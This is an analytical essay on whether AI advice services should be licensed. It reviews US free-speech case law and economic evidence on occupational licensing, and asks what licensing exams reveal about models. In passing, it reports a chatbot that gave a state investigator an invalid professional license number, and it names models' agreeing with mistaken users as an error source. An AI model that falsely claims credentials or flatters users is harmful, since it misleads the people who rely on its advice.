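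Under certification, an independent body would test AI services and let those that pass display its mark. Britain has long handled counseling in roughly this way. Anyone may work as a counselor there, but professional associations keep voluntary registers of people who meet their standards, and a public body accredits the registers. An AI therapy service could seek a similar mark, and users could still choose a service without one. But the people most in need of a reliable adviser may be the least likely to check for the mark.

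Fraud law covers deliberate deception, so it could apply to a company that knowingly sells a chatbot as a licensed doctor. Consumer protection law already applies to untested marketing claims such as DoNotPay's. Neither does much when a company describes its product honestly but the product gives wrong advice.

A legislature could let companies offer medical or legal advice without a license but hold them to the standard of a competent professional. Anyone harmed by careless advice would then have to sue for damages. But someone who loses $900 because of bad advice about a security deposit will rarely find a lawyer to take the case, and damages come too late for a patient who has died.

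Americans once relied on lawsuits in this way. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson recounts the history in her dissent in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Supreme Court case about what therapists may tell their clients. Many states abolished medical licensing in the mid-1800s, and malpractice suits rose steeply and took its place. States later brought licensing back. Legislators may have found lawsuits inadequate, but organized doctors had also lobbied for licensing, so Friedman's supporters can cite this history as evidence for their side.

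### How American courts review limits on speech

The constitutional argument depends on how strictly a court examines a law, and American courts have several standards.

- Strict scrutiny usually applies to a "content-based" rule, one that depends on the topic or message. The government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which a rule favors one opinion over another on the same topic.
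- Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral rules. The rule must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.
- Rational-basis review applies to most rules about conduct. The government needs only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins.

Several lower courts used to give less protection to "professional speech", what professionals say to clients in their work. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2018 in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, known as NIFLA.

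### NIFLA v. Becerra

The case concerned crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion. California required licensed centers to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to post a notice that they had no license. The Court ruled against both requirements by five votes to four.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that speech does not lose protection merely because a professional says it. He recognized that states have more room in two situations. They may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and they may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring surgeons to explain the risks before operating.

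Haupt (2018), in *The Limits of Professional Speech*, agrees with the Court's result but finds its reasoning incoherent. States require a license to give certain advice and hold professionals liable for bad advice, though they could do neither to an ordinary speaker. Haupt argues that the Court accepted this special treatment while denying that professional speech is a special category.

NIFLA also makes it harder to require disclosure instead of licensing. California's second notice told people only that a center was unlicensed, much like requiring a chatbot to say it isn't a therapist. The Court found that requirement unjustified and too burdensome. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels notes that a "Choose Life" billboard might have had to carry the notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court did not rule out a lighter requirement supported by better evidence. One line at the start of a conversation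 about health would be easier to defend than a warning before every answer.

### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who works only by talking. Some of her clients, including minors, want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with the sex of their bodies. In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Counselors who violated the law could be fined, put on probation or lose their license. Chiles accepted that the state could ban physical methods such as electric shocks, and challenged the law only as it applied to conversation. Two lower courts sided with Colorado because they saw the law as regulating treatment and affecting speech incidentally.

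On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's words did not become conduct just because the state called them a treatment. The law let her help a gay teenager accept being gay but forbade her to help one who hoped to change, so it discriminated by viewpoint. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review but left the ban on physical methods in place.

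Gorsuch argued that Colorado's theory would let a state turn any professional consensus into a limit on speech. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, so under that theory a state could then have punished counselors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

Colorado compared its law to three older kinds of regulation. The Court distinguished each of them, and its reasons matter for AI:

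- Licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs before practicing. A state's interest in qualifications does not automatically let it dictate a professional's point of view. The Court added that licensing of counselors is recent, with the first state bill adopted in 1976.
- Informed-consent laws accompany a physical procedure, which would be an assault without the patient's consent.
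- Malpractice law requires a patient to prove an injury that the professional's breach of duty caused. This leaves "breathing room" for speech, whereas Colorado could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but wrote separately to limit the ruling. She would treat Colorado's law the same way as one that banned therapists from affirming a teenager's gay identity. But a law that restricts a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". Medical care usually involves speech, so rules about care often refer to what a professional says. Kagan suggested that courts may not need to apply strict scrutiny to such rules if they pose no real risk of censorship.

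### Talk therapy as treatment

The American Psychological Association and other professional groups urged the Court to uphold Colorado's law, arguing that talk therapy is a health treatment even though it consists of words. Jackson, the only dissenter, agreed. She saw no reason why a state could ban a dangerous operation but not a harmful treatment delivered through speech.

Jackson also argued that medical standards must favor some viewpoints over others. A state can forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less while allowing advice to eat more. She quoted the legal scholar Robert Post, who wrote that in medical practice "we insist upon competence, not debate". Patients come to a professional because they cannot evaluate the medical literature themselves. Doctors who disagree with the standard of care can write papers and give speeches against it. Daniel Halberstam, whose work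 Jackson cited, told Michigan Law that the rule protecting a speaker on a street corner should not apply in the same way to professionals at work.

This is a good account of why people consult professionals, and the majority's answer to the dietician example is weak. The majority makes a better point about Colorado's law, which applied only to license holders. Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give a teenager the advice it forbade Chiles to give, and on that reading a chatbot could too.

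Jackson's theory does not fit AI well, though. She defines professional medical speech as what a health professional says to a patient, within the profession's expertise, to provide care. A chatbot is not a health professional and has taken on none of the duties her theory relies on. A state using her reasoning would do better to argue that the company is providing treatment without a license, as Pennsylvania has claimed against Character.AI.

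### Upsolve v. James

Chiles already had a license, but Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to give advice without one, so its case is closer to an AI company's. It plans to train volunteers who are not lawyers to help New Yorkers fill out the form for answering debt-collection suits. One of them, the Rev. John Udo-Okon, is a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often ask him about such suits. The advice would be free, and the volunteers would have to stay within a training guide reviewed by outside experts. Both sides agree that New York's ban on the unauthorized practice of law covers the volunteers' advice.

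A federal judge blocked enforcement of the ban against Upsolve in 2022. In September 2025 the Second Circuit agreed that the volunteers' advice was speech. New York had argued that it was regulating the application of legal skill to a client's facts, which happens before anyone speaks. The judges answered that the state would not prosecute a volunteer who worked out the advice but never gave it.

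But the court held that the licensing rule is content-neutral, and it lifted the order protecting Upsolve. New York requires a license to advise creditors as well as debtors, and anyone may still publish a general guide to debt law. The rule applies only to speech with a particular purpose and setting, namely legal advice for a particular client. The court had used the same reasoning in 2023 to uphold New York's licensing requirement for mental-health counselors against a challenge from a Virginia counselor who wanted to see New York clients by video.

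In March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan applied intermediate scrutiny and dismissed Upsolve's suit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he counted shielding people from incompetent or unethical representation as a substantial state interest. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that under this ruling no evidence could show that such a law restricts too much speech. On March 30, the day before it decided *Chiles*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal from the 2025 decision. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, but the justices could have told the lower court to reconsider in light of *Chiles* and did not.

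The case is back at the Second Circuit and appears to be still undecided as of early December 2026. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the main question is whether New York must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone.

Other appeals courts have ruled less favorably on licensing. The Fifth Circuit treated a Texas veterinarian's remote advice to pet owners as speech, and the Seventh Circuit found that an Indiana licensing law failed even intermediate scrutiny. An AI company might therefore win in Indiana with an argument that would fail in New York.

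### Which rules the speech argument threatens

*Chiles* has encouraged people who want less regulation of AI. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, reads it as a warning to states that relabel speech as conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also predicts effects well beyond conversion therapy. But a ruling on what a license holder may say does not settle who needs a license, and courts may not treat an AI's answers as speech at all.

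| Rule | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes sides on what an adviser may say | Colorado's law, applied to talk therapy | Strict scrutiny; almost always fails |
| Restricts a subject without taking sides | A ban on advice about drug doses | Unsettled; Kagan suggests more leniency |
| Requires qualifications before giving personal advice | New York's law license | Upheld so far in New York; less certain elsewhere |
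| Requires a license for an act | Prescribing a drug | Usually upheld |
| Punishes fraud | A company knowingly passing off a chatbot as a licensed doctor | Usually upheld |

The distinction between general and personal advice is hard to apply to chatbots because they can give both in the same conversation. An assistant that explains the deadline for answering a lawsuit resembles a published guide, which New York permits. If the user then uploads the court papers and asks which boxes to check, an assistant that answers is giving advice that Upsolve's volunteers are not allowed to give.

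A state that lets AI qualify for a license would also have a stronger legal defense than one that bars it entirely. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. New York can point out that Udo-Okon is free to go to law school. The state therapy bans include no exam that software could pass to qualify, so a court might ask why a test or a warning would not have been enough. No court appears to have decided this question.

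Acts are easier to regulate than speech. The *Chiles* majority stressed that Chiles prescribed nothing and used no physical methods. A prescription is more than an opinion because it authorizes a pharmacist to dispense a drug. Utah could therefore require a license for AI prescription renewals even if all medical advice were protected speech. The Cicero Institute's model act, which exempts most advice, comes close to this division between acts and speech.

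Legal work is harder to divide into speech and conduct. Representing someone in court goes beyond giving advice, and judges control who may appear before them. Drafting a motion is less clear, because it produces only words, but those words go to a court on behalf of a client. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether drafting and court appearances count as speech or conduct, so the status of Dela Torre's 21 motions would be unsettled.

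### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

A First Amendment claim requires a person or company whose rights the state has restricted. For a chatbot's answer, that could be the developer that trained the model or the user who asked the question.

The developer can argue that it decides, through training and written instructions, how the model should respond. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2024, recognizing that social media companies express themselves by choosing which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cautioned in that case that the answer might differ if a company left such choices to an AI, and nobody at OpenAI chooses the words of a particular answer about a rash.

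In 2025, a Florida judge let design claims against Character Technologies proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information. The case settled before any appeals court reviewed her decision, and higher courts do not appear to have resolved the issue since.

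The users' claim looks stronger, because the right to receive information doesn't depend on whether a human chose each word. This claim would also fit the economic argument, since a ban on AI legal advice would most hurt defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Jackson would give the right less force in medicine because, in her view, a patient's interest extends only to advice that meets the standard of care.

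Developers also take a risk if they claim a chatbot's answers as their own speech. If a company calls the chatbot's legal advice its own expression, opponents can argue that the company itself was advising the client. The claim would also weaken any defense under Section 230, which covers only what other people say.

### Outside the United States

The First Amendment does not bind other countries. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to protect health or other people's rights. Canada's Charter also permits "reasonable limits" on expression. To license AI advice, the French or Canadian government would have to justify any restriction on speech, but not under the tests in *Chiles*.

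Friedman's argument can apply anywhere, and some countries already follow part of it by choice. In England and Wales, most legal advice needs no license. The law reserves six kinds of work for authorized people, including conducting lawsuits and representing clients in court, and it protects the title "solicitor". A chatbot that explains a lease is doing what anyone there may do for pay. Parliament could change this with an ordinary statute, which British courts could not strike down.

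## What licensing has been shown to protect

Milton Friedman thought patients would lose little protection if governments stopped licensing doctors. People who want to license AI systems, or to reserve advice for licensed humans, assume that patients would lose a lot. Economists have tested these views with records on midwives, doctors, dentists, teachers, Uber drivers and others. Licensing had good results in the few studies of places that introduced it for the first time, and weaker results in the many studies of places that tightened existing rules.

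### How a license could make care better or worse

Patients usually can't judge a doctor's skill before treatment, and often can't afterward. If good and bad doctors can therefore charge about the same, few people will pay for long training, and the poorly trained may take over the market. Requiring a license can prevent this by keeping out anyone without the training.

Anderson, Brown and colleagues explain in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) how the same license could also make care worse. It may raise prices, leading some patients to turn to untrained helpers. License holders also face less competition, so they may shorten appointments or avoid rural areas. Residents' health could therefore decline even if a state's doctors improve. Measuring the full effect requires counting the people who went without care as well as those who received it.

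Licensed occupations tend to have fewer workers and higher pay, which many economists take as a sign that the workers have captured the regulator. Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, point out that pay would also rise if licensing improved the work and customers were willing to pay more for it. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on the quality of professional work, and good data are rare.

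### American midwives, 1900–1940

The strongest evidence for licensing comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. Most American women then gave birth at home, with a doctor or midwife in charge. In 1900 only eight states required midwives to have a license. Over the next four decades, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, many of them from puerperal fever, an infection that unwashed hands could spread.

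Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns adopted licensing for midwives. Anderson and colleagues used 1,296 yearly state records to compare changes in maternal deaths in these states with changes over the same years in states that had not adopted licensing. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so the effect on their own patients was probably larger, and Anderson and colleagues roughly estimate it at 18%.

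Doctors and nurses were learning more about hygiene in these years, but that does not seem to explain the fall in maternal deaths after the laws took effect. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, and those did not fall. Maternal deaths also showed no unusual decline in the years just before a law. Separate figures for cities from 1900 to 1917 showed a reduction of 6.7%, after allowing for each city's own trend.

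Requirements for midwives varied widely by state. Mississippi had no exam and judged midwives on character, cleanliness, intelligence and their reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required both an exam and a degree from a recognized school of midwifery. Maternal deaths fell by about 5% in states where basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer was enough, and by about the same amount where applicants had to pass an exam but did not need a degree. The estimated fall in states that required a degree was about 13%, but this estimate is too imprecise to establish that these laws worked better.

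Many of the laws also limited what midwives could do. Several states barred them from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor if labor became abnormal. Deaths from puerperal fever and from other causes both fell, which suggests that midwives had learned to keep clean, intervene less and call for help in time. The effect was larger in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

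Licensing does not seem to have reduced the number of professional midwives. Census records show a small increase, possibly due to chance, after the laws. But the census missed most of the untrained women who helped at a birth or two each year, so Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether the total number of people attending births fell.

Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet several studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too often and carried infections from their other patients. Licensing could not protect mothers from these dangers because the profession itself accepted the practices that caused them.

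Using birth records from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found a different result in states that began licensing midwives without nursing degrees. Home births rose by 20–30%, with little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. The license gave families in these states more choice. The Cicero Institute hopes its AI license would also expand choice, by permitting services that companies mostly cannot offer now.

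### Early licensing of doctors

Law and Kim studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930 and looked most closely at medicine. States with stricter medical licensing had fewer deaths among infants and mothers and from appendicitis, which competent doctors could help prevent at the time. They did not have fewer deaths from cancer or diabetes, or fewer deaths overall.

Anderson and colleagues note that Law and Kim had figures on maternal deaths for only two years, 1920 and 1930, and on appendicitis for only three. With so few years, other changes in the same states could explain these results.

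More recent evidence comes from the medical schools that closed around the time of the 1910 Flexner Report. In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (2025), Clay, Miller and colleagues found that closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%, but infant mortality fell by 8% and mortality among everyone else by 4%. They suggest that patients may have been better off with fewer poorly trained doctors. This is evidence about training more than about licensing, although most states let their medical boards turn away graduates of "inferior" schools.

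### Stricter rules compared with looser ones

Most other research compares the quality of work in states with stricter and looser license requirements. In 2015 the Obama White House reviewed twelve such studies and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher quality in only two, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015). The White House also reviewed eleven studies of prices and concluded that licensing raises them. The free-market John Locke Foundation quotes the finding on quality as evidence against licensing, but the sentence it quotes is about "more stringent licensing", not licensing in general.

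In a typical study, published in 2000, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits. Those who had grown up in the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental work cost more in those states.

Rules on supervision have a similar record. Anderson and colleagues describe a study that found no evidence that requiring doctors to supervise nurse midwives affected birth weight or injuries to babies, though the requirement did increase cesarean sections. Another study found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs had no effect on infant deaths but made children's checkups more expensive. These results are a reason to doubt that supervising AI will make it safer. But the nurses in these studies were already trained and licensed, so the doctor was a second safeguard, while a doctor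 supervising an AI system might be the only one.

The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* has 29 entries on research into licensing and quality. The Institute labels 12 as finding no effect, nine as mixed, five as finding that licensing improved quality and three as finding that it reduced it. The Institute campaigns against licensing and sues states over it, and two of the entries with no effect, on florists and tour guides, include its own reports. Even so, its labels do not support the claim that licensing never works. Nearly half the entries concern teachers or real estate agents, whose mistakes rarely cause deaths. Only two concern doctors. The Institute labels one of these, Law and Kim's study, as mixed, and the other, from 1984, found no effect on mortality.

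### Uber drivers and home repairs

Online platforms let researchers compare licensed and unlicensed workers in the same job. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares drivers in New York City, which licenses them, with drivers in New Jersey, using records of individual trips that include passengers' ratings and sensor data on driving. It also studies Houston, where the licensing requirement ended. Uber sends a request to a nearby driver, so whether a passenger gets a licensed driver is largely a matter of chance.

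Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing drivers improved service or safety. In Houston, the new drivers had the same ratings and drove the same way as those who had held licenses, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience. Uber had an obvious interest in the result, and an early draft of the paper lists one author as an Uber employee, but it also states that Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with the company. CLEAR's *Research*, a notice from an association of professional regulators, recommends judging licensing by measured outcomes instead of assuming that it works.

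Uber checks the unlicensed drivers' records, tracks every trip and can remove drivers with poor ratings, so the study tests whether a license adds anything to a company's own checks. An AI company could also monitor its service closely, but its users are less able to judge the service than Uber's passengers, who notice hard braking. A patient who is told the wrong drug dose by a chatbot may notice nothing until the dose does harm.

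*What We Know About Licensing and Reform Options*, a presentation by Nunn, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes similar evidence from two studies of online platforms for home repairs. In one, customers ignored whether a worker had a license and relied on other customers' reviews. In the other, licensing reduced the number of workers available and had no effect on demand. Licensing could still be useful, because a reviewer can report that an electrician was punctual and polite but cannot see the wiring inside the wall. But customers' indifference to licenses suggests that they might also ignore a certification mark for AI advice, which Friedman's followers would prefer to a license.

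### Pay, prices and supply

Researchers have much better evidence on how licensing affects wages and employment. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used a national survey of workers to study jobs that some states license and others don't, such as dental assisting, which requires a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They estimate that going from no licensing to full licensing raises wages in an occupation by 15% and reduces employment by 29%.

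They also estimated the effect on quality indirectly, from what customers were willing to pay. Customers valued licensed work more, but this offset only about 80% of the rise in price. Licensing reduced the occupation's total value to workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bore about 70% of that loss, mainly because higher wages did not fully compensate them for the time spent on required training.

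Kleiner and Soltas state that these findings are "uninformative" about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. By extending the trend in their data to such occupations, well beyond the jobs they observed, they projected that licensing would raise what customers would pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. Their method also assumes that customers judge the value of training correctly and that bad work harms nobody but the customer. Defenders of medical licensing reject the first assumption, and Nippon Life's legal bills are a counterexample to the second.

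Shortages of doctors show how licensing can reduce the care people receive. A US medical license requires medical school and at least some residency training, and *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) describes how regulatory caps on places in both continue to limit entry to the profession. The economist Timothy Taylor quotes the paper's figures on his blog, Conversable Economist. The US population grew by 50% from 1980 to 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by 34%. The country has 2.7 practicing doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

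Licensing human advisers limits their number, and each can see only so many patients. AI licensing would not cause shortages in the same way, because a single licensed model could serve any number of people. The costs would come from testing, legal work and delay rather than from years of wages given up to qualify, and users might pay more if only a few companies could afford to apply.

The most recent international comparison, Hartley and Kleiner's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (2026), covers 44 countries. The share of workers who need a license ranges from about 14% in Denmark to more than 40% in India and South Africa. Licensed workers earn 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. Licensing is more common in countries that are poorer, less well governed and have more informal work. Hartley and Kleiner caution that these relationships are descriptive and do not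 show that licensing makes a country poor. The study does not measure whether licensing improves the quality of work.

### Lawyers and counselors

There is little research on whether licensing improves the work of lawyers or counselors, and the Institute for Justice's list has no entry on either. Law and Kim included lawyers among their eleven occupations, but they examined why states licensed lawyers and whether licensing reduced their numbers, not whether it improved their work. They found that it had not reduced the number of lawyers, and that only architecture, dentistry, medicine and veterinary medicine had become harder to enter.

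The quality of lawyers' and counselors' work is hard to measure. A good lawyer can lose a weak case, and a client in therapy may recover or get worse for reasons unrelated to the counselor. Britain lets anyone work as a counselor, and England and Wales leave most legal advice unlicensed, so comparisons with the United States might help show what licensing does. But the countries also differ in their courts, health services and professional training, and a researcher would have to separate the effect of licensing from the effects of these differences.

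The case for licensing AI therapists and lawyers therefore relies on an analogy with midwives and doctors. Opponents also rely on analogy, because evidence about florists and Uber drivers is of little use in judging whether licensing would prevent missed suicide risks or court deadlines.

### Some gate or no gate

Every American state licenses doctors, so researchers can't compare them with unlicensed doctors and instead study differences in the states' rules. If one state requires 1,000 hours of training and another 1,500, a study can measure what the extra 500 hours add, but not what would happen if anyone could do the job. Nunn notes that the few studies of newly introduced licensing, in occupations that every state now licenses, found improvements. He concludes that the evidence does not suggest that abolishing licensing would leave quality unchanged.

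For most AI advice, governments are choosing between some licensing requirement and none. The midwife study is the closest match to that choice because it compares a market before and after regulation. It suggests that even an undemanding license can save lives when mistakes are deadly and patients cannot judge who is competent. The research on dentists and nurse practitioners gives reason to doubt that each further requirement will add to the benefit. A government that started with an undemanding license for AI could measure the results before making it stricter.

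The comparison with midwives has limits. Many untrained midwives in 1900 had never learned basic hygiene, so a few lessons could prevent many deaths. Current AI models have already learned the textbook material, and their worst errors are more likely to come from inventing facts, agreeing with a mistaken user or missing something the user left out. A licensing requirement would have to catch those faults to have a similar effect. Many AI companies also test their models before release and can be sued for the harm they cause, so a license would add less than it did in a market with no checks. However, a bad model could mislead millions of people before anyone noticed, far more than the few mothers a bad midwife endangered each year.

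### How boards discipline license holders

An entrance exam cannot protect patients from a doctor who becomes careless or abusive twenty years later. Discipline is meant to do that, but in a typical year medical boards and bar authorities publicly discipline well under 1% of license holders.

Kentucky's psychology board is one of the few whose cases researchers have examined in detail. Faber, Wu and Bartlett (2023), in *Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions of a state psychology licensing board*, found 65 disciplinary records from 2000 to 2020, or about three a year, in a state that had about 785 psychologists with doctorates in 2018. The cases included administrative failures, incompetent practice and abuse of clients. The board can fine a psychologist up to $1,000 per violation, and a psychologist who loses a license can usually ask for it back after three years. Eight of the board's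 nine members are psychologists.

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that boards are too lenient with established professionals. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she attended board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, mostly in Tennessee. According to Freakonomics Radio's *Is Professional Licensing a Racket?*, she concludes that boards keep bad practitioners in their jobs and good ones out, and fail to protect the public. A review from the Archbridge Institute, which favors looser licensing rules, mentions a licensed barber from Michigan who could not work in Tennessee because he could not pass its exam without an interpreter. The book focuses on doctors and lawyers, for whom the safety argument is strongest. Interviews and observation can show how boards reach bad decisions, but not how often this happens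 nationwide.

Boards have a reasonable defense for disciplining few doctors. Taking away a license ends someone's livelihood, so the law requires notice, evidence and a chance to be heard, and a contested case can take years. Many complaints are about disappointing results rather than misconduct, and some patients refuse to testify. Board members usually serve part-time and have few investigators. In a county with one doctor, a board may also decide that a doctor on probation is better than none. A low rate of discipline could also mean that screening works or that the threat of losing a license deters misconduct, although researchers have little evidence either way.

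Unlike Allensworth, Faber and colleagues argue that the Kentucky board was too harsh on psychologists early in their careers, and that it punished inconsistently. Their evidence is also limited. Some contributors had worked in Kentucky and already shared these concerns, and the interviews involved only five people, two of whom later withdrew their approval because they feared retaliation. Both criticisms could be true, since a board might punish a newcomer's paperwork error and forgive a senior colleague's repeated negligence.

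The Kentucky board also tried to stop a newspaper advice column that John Rosemond, a North Carolina psychologist, had written for 35 years. Rosemond sued and won in 2015. A board that tried to stop a newspaper column would probably claim even broader powers over chatbots.

### Five functions of a license

A license does several jobs at once, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

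| Function | How a license performs it | Evidence from human professions |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Training and exams keep out people below a minimum standard | Good for early midwives, weaker for early doctors; little sign that extra requirements help |
| Traceable identity | A public register links each adviser to a name, number and record | Useful in individual cases; hardly studied separately |
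| Enforceable duties | Professional rules give courts and boards a standard to apply | Lawsuits rose with early medical licensing; effect on patients unknown |
| Removal | A board can suspend or revoke the license | Boards seldom use it; effect on patients unknown |
| Protection of incumbents | Entry requirements reduce competition | Strong evidence of higher pay and fewer workers |

Pennsylvania's complaint against Character.AI shows why traceable identity matters. A chatbot gave a state investigator a license number, which the state could check and establish was invalid. But a government can keep a register of AI services without licensing them, just as it keeps lists of companies.

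Licensing may make professionals' duties easier to enforce. Law and Kim found that more malpractice suits reached state appeals courts after states tightened medical licensing, though they had expected that better doctors might face fewer suits. They think the new rules defined good practice more clearly, which made it easier for patients to win. But courts can also enforce duties without licensing: Justice Jackson recounts in *Chiles* that malpractice suits multiplied after states had abolished it. Legislatures can also write such duties for AI companies directly, as Utah did for suppliers of mental-health chatbots.

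Protecting incumbents benefits the professionals, not the public, and it helps explain where licensing spreads. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) found that a state was significantly more likely to regulate an occupation once the occupation's members had formed a state association, and concluded that both public and private interests spread licensing. Kleiner and Soltas note that new licensing laws often exempt people already in the job, so newcomers bear most of the burden. An AI law that exempted models already on the market would similarly favor today's largest developers, and would leave the most widely used models unexamined.

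Of licensing's functions, screening has the best evidence of protecting the public and is the hardest to replace with a register or a lawsuit. But the midwife laws combined instruction, exams, inspections and limits on practice, and New York City also made applicants attend at least 20 deliveries under a doctor's supervision. The mortality records cannot show how many lives each requirement saved.

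## Whether exams and supervised trials show that an AI gives safe advice

A medical board never sees most of a doctor's work. It licenses people who pass an exam and complete a supervised period because it expects them to practice safely afterward. Researchers have checked this expectation against records of patient deaths and lawyer discipline. Proposals to license AI extend the expectation to software, which can pass the same exams without the schooling that normally precedes them.

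### What exam scores predict about doctors

Doctors who did better on their licensing exams had slightly fewer patient deaths in a study of foreign medical school graduates, *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care by international medical school graduates* (Norcini et al., 2014). The study matched 2,525 doctors' scores on the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE with 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. A doctor who scored one standard deviation higher, or roughly 20 points, had about 4% fewer deaths, after allowing for how ill the patients were.

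In *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care*, Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2024) compared scores from all three steps of the exam with the outcomes of 196,881 hospital stays under 1,765 family doctors and general internists. For each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score, the odds that a patient died in the hospital were 5.5% lower, with a margin of error from about 1% to 10%. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died under one doctor, that difference would mean about 47 deaths under a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher.

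*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients. Doctors who scored in the top quarter on the specialty board exam had 8% fewer patient deaths within seven days than those in the bottom quarter, and 9% fewer readmissions. The ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of residency did not predict either outcome.

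Some plans rely on a supervised period to catch what exams miss, but supervisors may rate nearly everyone as ready, or hesitate to mark down someone they have worked beside for years. Residency probably still teaches doctors a great deal, but a model doesn't learn from a supervised period unless its developer changes it. An AI residency is therefore mainly an assessment, and residency has a weaker record at assessing doctors than at teaching them.

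These studies, like the research on stricter and looser licensing rules, include only practicing doctors, so they cannot show how patients would have fared with people who failed the exams.

### What bar scores predict about lawyers

The evidence for the bar exam is weaker. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared new Nevada lawyers' bar results with ratings of their work by supervisors, peers and judges, and found little relationship between the two.

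In the 1980s, four states stopped admitting some law graduates without an exam. Rozema used this change to study lawyer discipline in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021), and found that lawyers admitted with and without the exam received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. A small difference then appeared, and after twenty years it was larger but still modest.

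In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), Robert Anderson and Derek Muller found that California lawyers with weaker bar performance were more likely to be disciplined or disbarred, and predicted that a lower passing score would admit more such lawyers. They described the predictive power as modest and their public data as imperfect. Discipline is also a poor measure of competence, since lawyers often lose their licenses for taking clients' money, and bar exams don't test whether someone will do that.

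### What a pass means for a model

GPT-4 passed both the bar exam and the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in 2023. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions on sample USMLE exams correctly. A human candidate needs roughly 60% to pass. Models have improved since, so these exams no longer distinguish between leading models.

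OpenAI reported that GPT-4's bar exam score put it around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced this to a comparison with February test-takers, many of whom had failed before. Compared with people who passed, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Bergman proposes requiring an AI to match the median candidate, but whether an AI met that standard would depend heavily on which candidates the regulator counted.

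A regulator can also learn less from a model's high score than from a person's. Exam questions and close copies of them circulate online, so a developer may have unintentionally trained the model on them. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depend on familiar patterns. They replaced the correct answer in 68 medical questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The six models' scores fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The two models built to reason step by step lost the least, so newer models may be less vulnerable.

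The exam also leaves out most of what a doctor does. It doesn't test whether a candidate notices that a patient is confused, asks about a symptom the patient didn't mention, or admits to not knowing. Boards can leave these skills untested because human candidates have spent years under observation on hospital wards, but a model that passes the exam has not.

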